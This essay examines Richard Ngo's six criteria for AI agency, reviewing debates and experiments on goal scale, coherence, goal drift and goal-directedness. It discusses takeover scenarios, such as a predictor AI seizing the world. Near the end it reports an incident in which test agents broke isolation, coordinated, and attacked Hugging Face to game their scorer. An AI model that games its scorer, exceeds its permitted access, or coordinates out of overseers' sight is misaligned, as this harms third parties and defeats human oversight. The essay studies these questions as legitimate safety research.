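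Ngo imagined wanting to put a cup on a table, with a particular cup and table in mind and some idea of the actions involved. If this turned out to require world peace, he would forget about the cup rather than adopt world peace as a subgoal. He thought this was because concepts depend on context and it is clear when the context has changed drastically, not because he has safe values. On this account, a large-scale goal is one mentally tagged "ignore context", and some humans have such goals. But an agent could have the same goal defined only within reasonable limits, and Ngo was unsure which version training would produce by default. He found the limited version more natural for tasks such as managing a specific factory.

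The reader was not convinced, and argued that humans launch rockets although nobody trained them to, so an AI might also come to seek influence without being trained to. The reader also asked whether relying on common sense to keep the AI within reasonable limits assumes that it is already aligned. Ngo answered that common sense might be hard to avoid. Minds may not extrapolate to crazy edge cases by default, and an AI that learns to obey instructions will do well in training only if it understands what people mean by them. This is a fair answer about understanding, but it doesn't settle the question about motivation, because an AI can know what people meant and still pursue a different goal.

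Ngo's last example was ordering a coffee. Ordering ten coffees might raise the chance of getting one by 1%, but most people won't do that, partly because of the cost. If a coffee is worth £5 to you and costs £3, the extra nine would cost £27 and the added certainty would be worth only five pence. But Ngo thought that many people wouldn't order ten even if cost were no obstacle, because their goal is "get a coffee", not "ensure that I have coffee with maximum probability". Some people approach all their goals this way, and he asked why an AI couldn't too.

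The reader who had compared two systems trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis accepted the distinction, but would have classed it as a difference in agency, not in goals. To see who is right, suppose two mathematical AIs have never tried to seize any computers. One has the goal of getting the proof by any means, but has never considered seizing computers. The other's goal is to work out the proof with what it has, much as a marathon runner's goal is to run the distance, which a taxi to the finish wouldn't achieve. If someone then mentions an unguarded data centre, only the first AI takes it over.

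Before the data centre came up, only a narrow range of plans held back the AI that wanted the proof by any means, so the reader is right that this AI lacked agency. The AI that resembles the runner doesn't lack agency, and it could pursue its goal as thoroughly as you like. Ngo's cup case is different again. He has no view about whether world peace is an acceptable way of moving a cup, because his goal isn't defined for cases that strange. This makes it hard to predict what a very intelligent agent with such a goal would do if it kept thinking about the case and had to decide how the goal applied.

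In another reply, Ngo wrote that he had mostly been looking for a better definition of agency so that he could describe "highly agentic agents without large-scale goals". But scale is one of his six criteria, so an agent without large-scale goals can't be maximally agentic by his definition. It can still be highly agentic if it scores well on the other five, and perhaps that is all he meant. It would be simpler to drop scale from the list and treat it as a property of an agent's goals, like whether they are good or bad. Then the AI that resembles the runner would be a full agent with a limited goal, which is the case Ngo wanted to describe.

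One argument for keeping scale on the list is that Ngo presents the criteria as abilities, and caring about the distant future requires the ability to represent it. A system that can't predict anything beyond tomorrow can't choose between actions by their effects next year. Foresight is an ability, as planning is, but it is only half of what Ngo means by scale, since an agent can foresee an effect and be indifferent to it.

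### How a small goal might become a large one

Ngo didn't expect training tasks to last as long or reach as far as the real tasks people care about, so training would not directly select AGIs for large-scale goals. He thought they would probably acquire such goals anyway, as humans did. Humans evolved in small communities, and evolution never favoured people who cared about what would happen several centuries later. Yet some people now aspire to influence the whole world over centuries or millennia.

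Ngo's explanation is that goals are made of concepts, and concepts generalize to new cases. If you discovered that your life had been a simulation and woke up in a similar but real world, you would probably still want good food and fulfilling relationships. An AI might likewise transfer its attitudes from objects in a simulation to their counterparts in the much larger real world. If training always rewarded it for gathering resources, it might come to want as many resources as possible. Agents trained through small-scale competition might still want to outdo each other on a very large scale.

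In the *Commentary on AGI Safety From First Principles*, Ben Garfinkel said he didn't find it natural to call this "generalisation". Ngo answered with the example of someone who has been trained on the goal of becoming the most important person in their tribe, and then learns that there are a million other tribes. They might still want to be the most important person in their tribe, or they might want to be the most important person they know of. Rohin Shah suggested that the word was causing the trouble, because saying that a system "generalises to doing X" means only that it does X in situations unlike its training, not that X is the right thing to do.

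Kokotajlo described the same case in terms of selection. Evolution selected your ancestors because they became important in their tribes, so you have inherited some quality that made them important. It might be "seeks to become the most important person" or "seeks to become the most important person in their tribe". While your ancestors dealt with only one tribe, both would have worked equally well, so which one you have is basically random. But the version without the tribe is simpler, and Kokotajlo thought this might make it more likely.

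In a simple model, training produces a goal with probability proportional to 2^(−L), where L is the length of the goal's description in bits. If specifying "in their tribe" takes three more bits, the unrestricted goal is 2³ = 8 times as likely. But L depends on which concepts the mind already has. Someone who grew up in a single tribe may have a short, basic concept of "us" but no concept of people in general. For that person, "be first among us" is the simpler goal, and the wider one has to be built from extra concepts.

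Human history isn't clear evidence for the wider version either. In another thread of the *Commentary*, the philosopher Will MacAskill remarked that people are primarily motivated to benefit themselves and those closest to them. If so, most people's goals stayed small as their world grew, and those who want to shape the next millennium are exceptions. Ngo still has reason to worry, because a few ambitious people can have enormous effects, and a few ambitious AIs might too.

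Ngo and Kokotajlo also argued about an AI whose training rewards accurate predictions. Kokotajlo imagined evolving such an AI with the ability to act. At first it might walk into a pitch-black hole, where it's easy to predict what it will see next. With enough selection, he expected it to take over the world and make it simple and secure, so that it could go on predicting forever. Ngo thought this reasoning was too high-level. Taking over the world would improve the AI's predictions, but he thought one also has to explain how it acquired the motives and skills to do so during training, when a takeover wasn't possible.

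Ngo imagined an AI trained to answer questions about the internet, which it can read but not edit. The AI might end up with the goal of predicting the world, which would give it a reason to control the world, or with the goal of understanding the world, which would not. Kokotajlo was unsure what "understanding" meant here, and thought planning would be useful even with unlimited data, for example to reach an answer with less computation. Neither of them could say which goal the training would produce, and Ngo said it would depend on the details.

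Ngo expected researchers to aim deliberately for AIs whose goals extend over longer periods, because some valuable jobs need them. For example, an AI that runs a large company has to be willing, as well as able, to choose between actions based on their worldwide results over years or decades.

### Long tasks and distant concerns

AI agents can now finish much longer tasks than they could in 2020, though this is not necessarily progress on Ngo's scale criterion. The best-known measure of task length comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and updates its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as it tests new models. METR estimates how long a human expert takes on each of over a hundred software tasks, then fits a curve that predicts an AI agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its predicted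 chance of success is 50%.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon of a later model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, between 8 minutes and an hour when the model can't write out its reasoning, so the two figures aren't comparable.

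In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) explains that a horizon of 16 hours means an AI can replace 16 hours of serial human labour with a 50% success rate. METR adds that AIs are usually much faster than people at the tasks they solve, so the agent may work for much less than 16 hours. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, points out that the number of steps in a task, the amount of text a model can attend to at once and the persistence of its memory can vary independently. Software around a model can carry it through a long task by repeatedly summarising what has happened so far, so the model doesn't need to attend to the whole task at once.

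Ngo's scale criterion concerns which effects influence an agent's choices, regardless of how long the task takes. An agent might spend the equivalent of two working days rewriting a tax program without caring whether anyone runs it. Signing a will takes five minutes, but it may reflect more concern for the distant future than anything else a person does that year.

The reasons that horizons have grown also suggest that they measure ability, not concern. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributes the growth mainly to models' greater reliability, ability to adapt to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. In a January update, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, but this doesn't imply that models' concern for the future has grown at the same rate.

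Longer tasks could still encourage larger-scale goals indirectly. Training on a week-long task rewards choices that lead to good results at the end of the week, and by Ngo's argument about generalisation, the system might also come to care about outcomes beyond that week.

### Experiments on patience

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025), in *EconEvals*, tested language models' patience more directly by asking 16 models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. They asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options half the time, and calculated the interest rate that best fitted each model's answers. For example, a model that starts choosing to wait a year once the later sum reaches $105 behaves as if money earned about 5% a year.

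The answers were mostly consistent. Every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for reliability, and newer models tended to score higher. When Fish and colleagues gave the user one of 36 names, the name had no significant effect on the implied interest rate, while the choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation.

Other tests have produced messier results. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied both the delay and the extra money for waiting. However patient a chooser is, they should become more willing to wait as the extra money grows and less willing as the delay grows. Most of the models, including several that reason before answering, didn't show this pattern. The two studies used different prompts and measured different things. The *EconEvals* reliability score mostly measures whether a model responds sensibly to larger sums, which a model can do without responding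 sensibly to longer delays.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, compared models with humans. Psychologists often model human impatience with the formula

V = r / (1 + kt),

where r is the reward, t is the delay in days and k measures impatience. The human comparison group had a k of about 0.013, which makes $100 in 100 days worth about $43 today. The language models' values were three to eight times lower. With k = 0.004, the same $100 is worth about $71.

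This doesn't show that the models care more about the future than people do, because a system that ignored the dates and always took the larger sum would have a k of zero and look perfectly patient. Rios-Sialer and colleagues' other main test suggests that something like this can happen. They offered Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, either $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and gave it a deadline of between one and five years. Only the $20,000 could arrive in time, but the model chose the larger sum in 47% to 53% of cases. Its choice depended on the order of the options. The size of the larger sum made almost no difference, so the near-even split didn't come from weighing the options and finding them close.

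When the researchers gave the test to 29 other models, only leading commercial ones, such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models reached that score with a crude rule that failed at longer deadlines. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also added a vector to Qwen3-4B's activations, which multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. So the model represents something about time that can influence its choices, though it often doesn't use it sensibly.

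None of these experiments establishes whether the model's answers reflect its own patience or someone else's. In *EconEvals* the money goes to a user, and good advice depends on the interest a bank would pay rather than on the adviser's own patience. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model had to choose between 20 cents in four weeks and a smaller amount immediately. When asked how it had picked the point at which to switch between them, it replied that it had no preferences of its own and had used "a model of common human decision-making". That explanation may be no more accurate than the reasons other models have invented for words that researchers inserted into their replies. But if it is right, the model was predicting how impatient people would be.

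A better test of scale would look at what an agent does without being asked about time. Suppose a coding agent is writing a payroll program. The quickest way to store dates will stop working in January 2038, and a safer way takes an extra hour. If the agent chooses the safer way, a problem more than a decade away may have changed what it does today. Or it may be following a convention it picked up from other programs, in which case it is no more consequentialist about dates than the cyclist who ends up at the closed bridge. To find out, we could tell it that the company will delete the program next week. An agent that cares about the outcome should then store the dates the quick way.

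## Coherence in one system and in a group

Ngo's fifth criterion, coherence, is the extent to which all of a system works towards the single plan it judges best.

Suppose an AI runs a hotel. Its planning component finds that the best plan for May is to hold forty rooms for a conference that will pay double. Its pricing component, which learned to fill as many rooms as possible every night, starts selling those rooms at a discount. The system has found the best plan, but one of its components is undoing it. People do much the same when they set an alarm for six, then switch it off and stay in bed.

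### Other meanings of the word

Decision theory counts a system as coherent if its preferences satisfy the consistency axioms, and a divided system can meet that test. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* gives the example of two people who keep swapping the driver's seat and want to go to different places. Suppose one wants to go north and the other east on a grid of roads, and they swap every hour. Driving alone at 60 kilometres an hour, either would get 600 kilometres in their chosen direction in ten hours. Together they end up 300 kilometres north and 300 kilometres east. But a single driver heading for that spot could have taken the same route, so the route doesn't violate the axioms. A united system can also fail the test, if it puts all its effort into swapping A for B, then B for C, then C for A.

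Rohin Shah argued that the axioms give no reason to expect advanced AI to be goal-directed. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, lists Ngo as agreeing with Shah, and argues against them both. Grace argues that inconsistent strategies waste effort, as when a company goes through three chief executives who each reverse the last one's policies. That seems a better argument for unity in Ngo's sense than for the axioms. The two drivers waste petrol because both steer, even if an observer could find a consistent preference that fits their route.

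Coherence also doesn't require keeping one goal for life, as Ngo agreed in his exchange with Adam Shimi. Ngo added that a few minutes would be too short, and Shimi was then happy to treat coherence as having the same goal for "long enough". This leaves out Ngo's other condition, that the whole system has to be working towards the goal. How long is long enough presumably depends on the plan. The hotel AI has to stick with the conference until May, but its owner could give it a new goal in June without making it less coherent.

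Reliable performance is also different from coherence. A perfectly united hotel AI will lose money if it forecasts demand badly. And if the pricing component always overrides the others, the system will behave predictably even though its components remain divided.

### Consistent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured coherence in the decision theorist's sense. They assembled 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them. They put each pair in both orders and took several samples, which gave a probability that the model would choose x over y. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average μ and a spread σ, so that

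P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is one unit better than y on average and both spreads are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

These utilities predicted choices better in larger models, and preference cycles were rarer. In the largest models, three outcomes formed a cycle less than 1% of the time. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers to the three pairwise comparisons are cycles.

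This is good evidence that large models give consistent answers, though the method hides one kind of inconsistency. The researchers average over both orders of the options, so a model that always picks the first option appears indifferent between the two. More importantly, the models only answered questions and didn't have to carry anything out.

Another experiment by Mazeika and colleagues is slightly closer to Ngo's criterion because it compares what a model ranks first with what it picks. They asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum, and checked whether it named the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time. But naming a painting takes very little coordination. The hotel AI could answer every such question correctly while its pricing component kept selling the rooms.

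### Behaviour that a simple reward would explain

Ngo later helped to develop a measure of coherence based on behaviour alone, which sits a little oddly with his earlier case for cognitive definitions. Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024), in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, start from the idea that a coherent agent does nearly as well as possible by some objective. Since any behaviour is optimal for some objective, they ask how often a behaviour would turn up if one first chose the objective at random. For a policy π, which specifies an action for every state the agent can be in, coherence is

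C(π) = P(π | random reward, then an optimal policy for it) / P(π | random policy).

A world with two rooms is small enough to work out by hand. In each room the agent can stay or cross to the other, so there are four policies, each with a probability of 1/4 if we pick one at random. If each of the four actions has a random reward between −1 and 1, an extremely patient agent should find the most rewarding loop and stay in it forever. There is a 17/48 chance that the best loop is staying in the left room, the same chance that it is staying in the right room, and a 7/24 chance that it is going back and forth.

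The policy "get to the left room and stay there" therefore has a coherence of 17/48 ÷ 1/4, or about 1.42, and going back and forth has a coherence of about 1.17. "Stay wherever you are" has a coherence of zero, because the two rooms are almost never equally good and a patient agent that starts in the worse one would leave.

Xu and colleagues used worlds with ten states and four actions, which allow over a million policies, so they couldn't calculate the probabilities this way. Instead, they trained a classifier to distinguish policies that were optimal for a random reward from policies chosen at random. In most tests they used sparse rewards, which give nothing for many actions, because they regard such objectives as simpler. A policy's coherence is the classifier's odds that it belongs to the first group. If the classifier gives an 80% probability, the coherence is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

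The most useful clue was the number of states in which the policy stayed forever. Policies with many such states were more likely to be random, as in the two rooms, while those that kept more options open were more likely to be optimal for something. But in worlds with less structure, optimal policies were spread out almost as evenly as random ones, so the classifier had little to detect. A follow-up, *Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies*, applied the measure to standard training environments from OpenAI. Its classifiers also gave the expected answers for policies that intuitively seemed coherent or incoherent.

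This measures how well a simple objective accounts for a system's behaviour, regardless of what happens inside it. Xu and colleagues intend this because they think an AI that reliably steers the world towards some outcome could be dangerous even without representing an objective. The drawback is that the two quarrelling drivers would count as one traveller heading north-east.

### Keeping to an assigned goal

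Other researchers have tested something closer to Shimi's version of coherence, which is whether an agent keeps its goal for long enough. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions gave the agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. A rival goal, such as maximising profit, required buying different shares. The agent then received news of competitors doing well and emails from unhappy stakeholders, but it was never told to change its goal.

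The drift score compares this run with one that had no pressure. If the agent put 80% of its budget into the right shares without pressure and 60% under pressure, its score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. Telling the agents that this was their only goal nearly eliminated the drift.

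In a second, harder test, the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a means of reducing emissions, then return to its original goal when that phase ended. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from that goal after a profit phase of only 16 steps.

Agents that failed this test kept doing what they had been doing, so they could be called too constant as easily as too changeable. Arike and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the agents were copying the pattern of their own earlier actions. When they replaced the profit phase with meaningless text of the same length, drift fell sharply in most cases, so distance from the original instructions was probably not the main cause.

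The agents also drifted from their goal more by failing to sell shares than by buying them. An agent that spends its new money on clean companies but keeps its old shares in dirty ones is serving two goals. This is the closest these experiments come to detecting disunity in Ngo's sense.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the work with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These showed practically no drift over 30 steps of pressure. But when the models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued its drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across versions of the experiment.

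In one version, most models recognised that they should now be maximising profit and spent their new money accordingly, but they again kept old shares, in this case the environmental ones that GPT-4o mini had bought. Unclear instructions explain some of this behaviour. GPT-5-mini struggled to follow its goal fully until Menon and colleagues spelled out that its budget included shares it already held. Other models kept old shares even with the clearer instructions. They therefore knew the goal and could pursue it, but part of their portfolio still served a different one.

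### Systematic and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether very capable AIs will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal. They ran the same model many times on the same task and split its average error into a systematic and a random part:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the hotel AI should order 10 crates of oranges a week. One version always orders 14, so its average squared error is 16, all of it bias. A second version orders 6 half the time and 14 the other half. Its average squared error is also 16, but its orders average 10, so all the error is variance. A third orders 11 half the time and 15 the other half. Its orders average 13, so it has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 4, which add up to an average squared error of 13.

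Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 for the first version, 1 for the second and 4/13 (about 0.31) for the third. Because it's a share, it can rise while performance improves. If the third version learns to order 9 or 13, its error falls from 13 to 5 and its error-incoherence rises to 0.8, although its orders are no more scattered than before.

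The study tested models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about safety. For most tasks, the researchers took at least 30 samples per question. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that was random. This pattern also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so the fact that harder questions take longer doesn't fully explain it.

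In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the errors of larger models were less random on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced their bias much faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

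Hägele and colleagues predict that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal. The experiments support only part of this prediction. The questions had right answers, which the models' training had presumably rewarded, so the experiments had little chance of revealing a wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues say that these tasks involved no meaningful mismatch between what training rewards and what developers intend. They worry that bias would come to dominate as models improve if there were such a mismatch.

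Randomness between runs also differs from disunity within a run. An AI that picked a goal at random every morning and pursued it single-mindedly all day would have high error-incoherence but be very coherent by Ngo's standard, provided a day is long enough for its plans. The hotel AI whose pricing component always wins, by contrast, would have an error-incoherence of zero.

Averaging several attempts is one way to reduce the random part. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers over E attempts, variance fell in proportion to 1/E and bias stayed the same. An agent that acts in the world usually can't do this, since it would have to undo one attempt before making the next.

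### When the agent is a group

The hotel AI, with its conflicting components, is something like a group. Ngo thought his six criteria could apply to a group of AIs, because the abilities don't have to be in a single neural network. But he warned that a group's agency might not follow in any simple way from its members' agency.

A group may struggle even to decide which plan is best. Suppose three AIs run the hotel by majority vote. The first prefers refurbishing, then advertising, then saving the money. The second prefers advertising, then saving, then refurbishing. The third prefers saving, then refurbishing, then advertising. Each AI's preferences are consistent, but the group prefers refurbishing to advertising, advertising to saving, and saving to refurbishing, each by two votes to one. The group therefore has no best plan to unite behind unless a further rule or member decides among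 the three.

Ngo thought a group's coherence would depend heavily on how its members interacted during training. If they learned mainly to cooperate, the group would be more likely to be a goal-directed agent, even if none of its members was highly agentic. He also saw good reasons to expect some competition, which would make the group less coherent. Competition might also increase short-term influence-seeking, since each member would have learned to gain influence to beat the others. If the members had never interacted in training, their cooperation would depend on how well their existing skills generalised. Ngo noted that AIs might be able to earn trust in ways humans can't, such as by sending a potential ally a copy of themselves to inspect.

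The other factor Ngo discusses is specialisation, which could make a group much more agentic than any of its members. One AI might forecast without making plans, another might plan without being able to act, and a third might carry out orders without looking beyond the next one. Ngo sees a possible safety benefit, because people could use some of the specialists without deploying the whole group.

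Copies of one agent are the opposite case. Ngo expected them to understand each other well and largely share goals, so he thought we might learn how goal-directed the group would be by studying the original. But copies share a goal only if it is about the same outcome, such as curing malaria. If each copy wants to win a chess tournament itself, their goals have identical descriptions but only one of them can succeed.

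### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. It meant to isolate them from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the agents' messages and reasoning on behalf of two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

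Many of the agents had tasks that a fault in the test had made impossible. They looked for a general way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. The attack grew out of this effort, and its main purpose seems to have been to find out how the scorer worked.

The agents divided up the work. One of them issued roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. The agents also developed signals for claiming a job or calling a halt. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone. This fits Ngo's claim that a group can be more agentic than its members, at least for planning, since the group explored several large projects at once.

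How united the agents were depends partly on which ones we count. The 700 were 58% of the agents that used the message board during the week, but on the afternoon of 11 July they were the vast majority of those active on it. They were at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched. The agents that found the board usually had impossible tasks, so the group largely consisted of agents with the same problem.

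A shared problem can produce cooperation without a shared final goal. Passengers on a stranded train may organise themselves and then go their separate ways once it moves. Similarly, each agent could gain from a general method of fooling the scorer, even if it cared only about its own result. The best evidence of a shared final goal is that some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. However, some of those agents believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they may have thought they had little to lose.

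The agents also did not all follow one plan. Several projects ran side by side, and the agent that handed out many assignments complained of too much duplicated effort. A reader noted in the LessWrong discussion of the investigation that at least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

The incident provides little evidence about how well different kinds of AI would cooperate. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, reports that one internal OpenAI model was the main participant, and estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The participants were therefore close to Ngo's case of a group of copies. The investigators also had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyse over a thousand very long transcripts, and they describe these agents as often unreliable.

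It's also unclear whether the agents worked out how to cooperate that week or had learned to earlier. Greenblatt notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. If cooperating on those boards helped them earn rewards, training may have taught them to act as a group. The incident would then be an example of the factor Ngo thought most important, but the investigation covered almost nothing before 7 July.

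## Whether the six abilities can come apart, and whether they must be trained for

Ngo thought that an AI could score very high on some of his criteria and very low on others. That could mean that the definitions allow it, that real systems' scores vary independently, or that training can produce one ability without the rest. Some of these claims can be true while others are false. For example, height and weight are defined separately, but taller people tend to be heavier, and a person can still gain weight without growing taller.

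### What the definitions presuppose

In a comment under *AGI safety from first principles*, Adam Shimi suspected that self-awareness, planning and consequentialism together make "an optimizer in disguise". Another comment raised the question of whether a system needs self-awareness and planning to be consequentialist.

Consequentialism requires some planning and self-awareness, because an agent that ranks plans by their outcomes must have plans to rank and must expect its actions to make a difference. But it requires only a little of each. Someone who picks whichever of two bus shelters will keep her drier is comparing two very short plans, and all she has to know about herself is where she will be standing. Her choice is as consequentialist as any other, even though she scores low on planning.

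Self-awareness and planning don't together make a system an optimiser, because neither involves ranking anything, although the comment also suggested that they basically do. A traveller could write out forty routes across Europe, knowing that he will be the one making the trip, and then pick one at random.

Scale depends on consequentialism, because distant effects can change how an agent ranks its plans only if it ranks them by their outcomes. Coherence and flexibility require a plan, but not consequentialism. For example, a monk who chooses his plans by the rules of his order, rather than by their outcomes, can still put his whole effort into the day's plan and rearrange it if the chapel floods.

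Suppose each ability is either completely absent or present to some degree. Six abilities then give 2⁶ = 64 combinations, but the definitions rule out most of them. A system that makes no plans can have self-awareness or nothing, which is 2 combinations. One that plans without self-awareness may or may not have coherence and flexibility, which gives 4. One that has both self-awareness and planning may have neither consequentialism nor scale, consequentialism alone, or both, and each of these can go with any of the 4 combinations of coherence and flexibility, which gives 12. That leaves 18 possible combinations. If we start with a system that has all six abilities and remove one completely, others may go with it:

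| Ability removed | Abilities lost with it |
|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Consequentialism, scale |
| Planning | Consequentialism, scale, coherence, flexibility |
| Consequentialism | Scale |
| Scale | None |
| Coherence | None |
| Flexibility | None |

So scale, coherence and flexibility are the only abilities an AI can lack while having the other five. The entry for consequentialism is debatable, because an AI might follow a rule against doing anything it predicts will hurt people a century from now. Its choices would be sensitive to distant effects even though it never ranked outcomes.

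Ngo's criteria are matters of degree, so the table is less important than it may seem. A Go program, for instance, can play very well with very little self-awareness. Once a system has the minimum self-awareness and planning, the definitions allow its other scores to vary a lot.

Some later lists include such dependencies in their definitions. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven graded capacities. Expectation combines the capacities to represent the world and to have goals. Autonomy is the capacity to exercise the other six without outside control. Chai and Railton call the seven a connected "functional kind" because together they let a system pursue a goal over time. They still expect systems to have some of these capacities to a much greater degree than others. A sponge larva, for example, can swim towards light, dodge threats and find a place to settle on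 a reef, but it can't plan.

### Having an ability and using it

Ngo's criteria concern abilities that a system applies, so a system can score low either because it lacks an ability or because it doesn't use it. It is often impossible to tell which from behaviour alone. Arghal and colleagues note that an agent that keeps failing may be pursuing the goal as well as it can.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

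GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the result it would get if it made full use of its capabilities. A score of 0 means that it does no better than chance, and 1 means that it does as well as it can.

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several virtual blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It can measure each block any number of times, but each reading has a random error of about 10%. Averaging nine readings cuts the error to a third.

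With four blocks, two picked at random have an average total height of 15 centimetres, and the two tallest have an average total of 17. If a model can measure well enough to average 16.8 but only averages 16.2, its score is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67. A model that measures less accurately and also averages 16.2 scores 1 if that is the best it can do.

To estimate R*, Everitt and colleagues tested the parts of each task separately. They asked the model only to estimate one block's height, recorded its errors, and simulated which blocks it would choose if it measured as carefully in the full task. In a second task, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, it also had to build the towers while the environment sometimes replaced its action with a random one or showed it an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last task combined these demands with the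 noisy measurements.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task, and the longer context didn't explain the drop in performance. On the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking them. In Ngo's terms, this looks more like a lapse in coherence than in planning, since the model thought of the better plan but didn't follow it.

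Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness on some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. More capable models were not reliably more goal-directed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built a specified set of towers almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the arrangement. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on the measuring task, though not to the level it could have reached.

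The models' ranking was roughly the same on all four tasks. It was also similar, apart from the Gemini models, when the researchers made a tower collapse and recorded how much of it each model rebuilt. Everitt and colleagues conclude that goal-directedness is to some extent a property of the model rather than of the task. If they are right, a model that doesn't use its full ability when measuring will tend not to use it when thinking and building either.

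That is only weak evidence about Ngo's list, because the study gives each model a single score for effort and doesn't grade the six abilities. It also covers only eight models in one toy environment. The researchers had to leave out models that reason at length before answering, because these kept inventing the environment's replies. A model that stops measuring early may also be pursuing another goal, since developers often train models to give short answers and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block nine times.

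### Scores across many systems

To find out whether the six abilities vary independently, someone would have to score many systems on all of them and report the correlations. Nobody appears to have done this.

The closest work is *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), which uses factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying traits behind many measurements. It treats being planful and being deliberate as separate traits. A deliberate agent spends much of each step analysing what it has just observed, which it would need to do to revise its plans well. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8 were the most planful models, and GPT-5.1, o3 and o4-mini were the least. But OpenAI doesn't release its models' raw reasoning, so a model that planned in its raw reasoning could look less planful than it is.

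In *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, Presgraves (2026) graded six AI products on seven dimensions, including self-awareness and goal formation. The scores on these two dimensions had a correlation of 0.32 while the products were working on a task. But five of the six products got the same score for self-awareness, so the correlation depends entirely on the sixth, which Presgraves built and graded himself.

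Studies of ordinary benchmarks, which measure success at tasks, have used much larger samples. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 language models on 10 benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared models' rankings on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

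Scores on tests of Ngo's six abilities would probably correlate, since newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything. But that wouldn't show that the abilities depend on each other. Foot size and vocabulary also correlate among children, because both increase with age. A better test would be to compare models of similar general ability and check whether the better planners are also more flexible.

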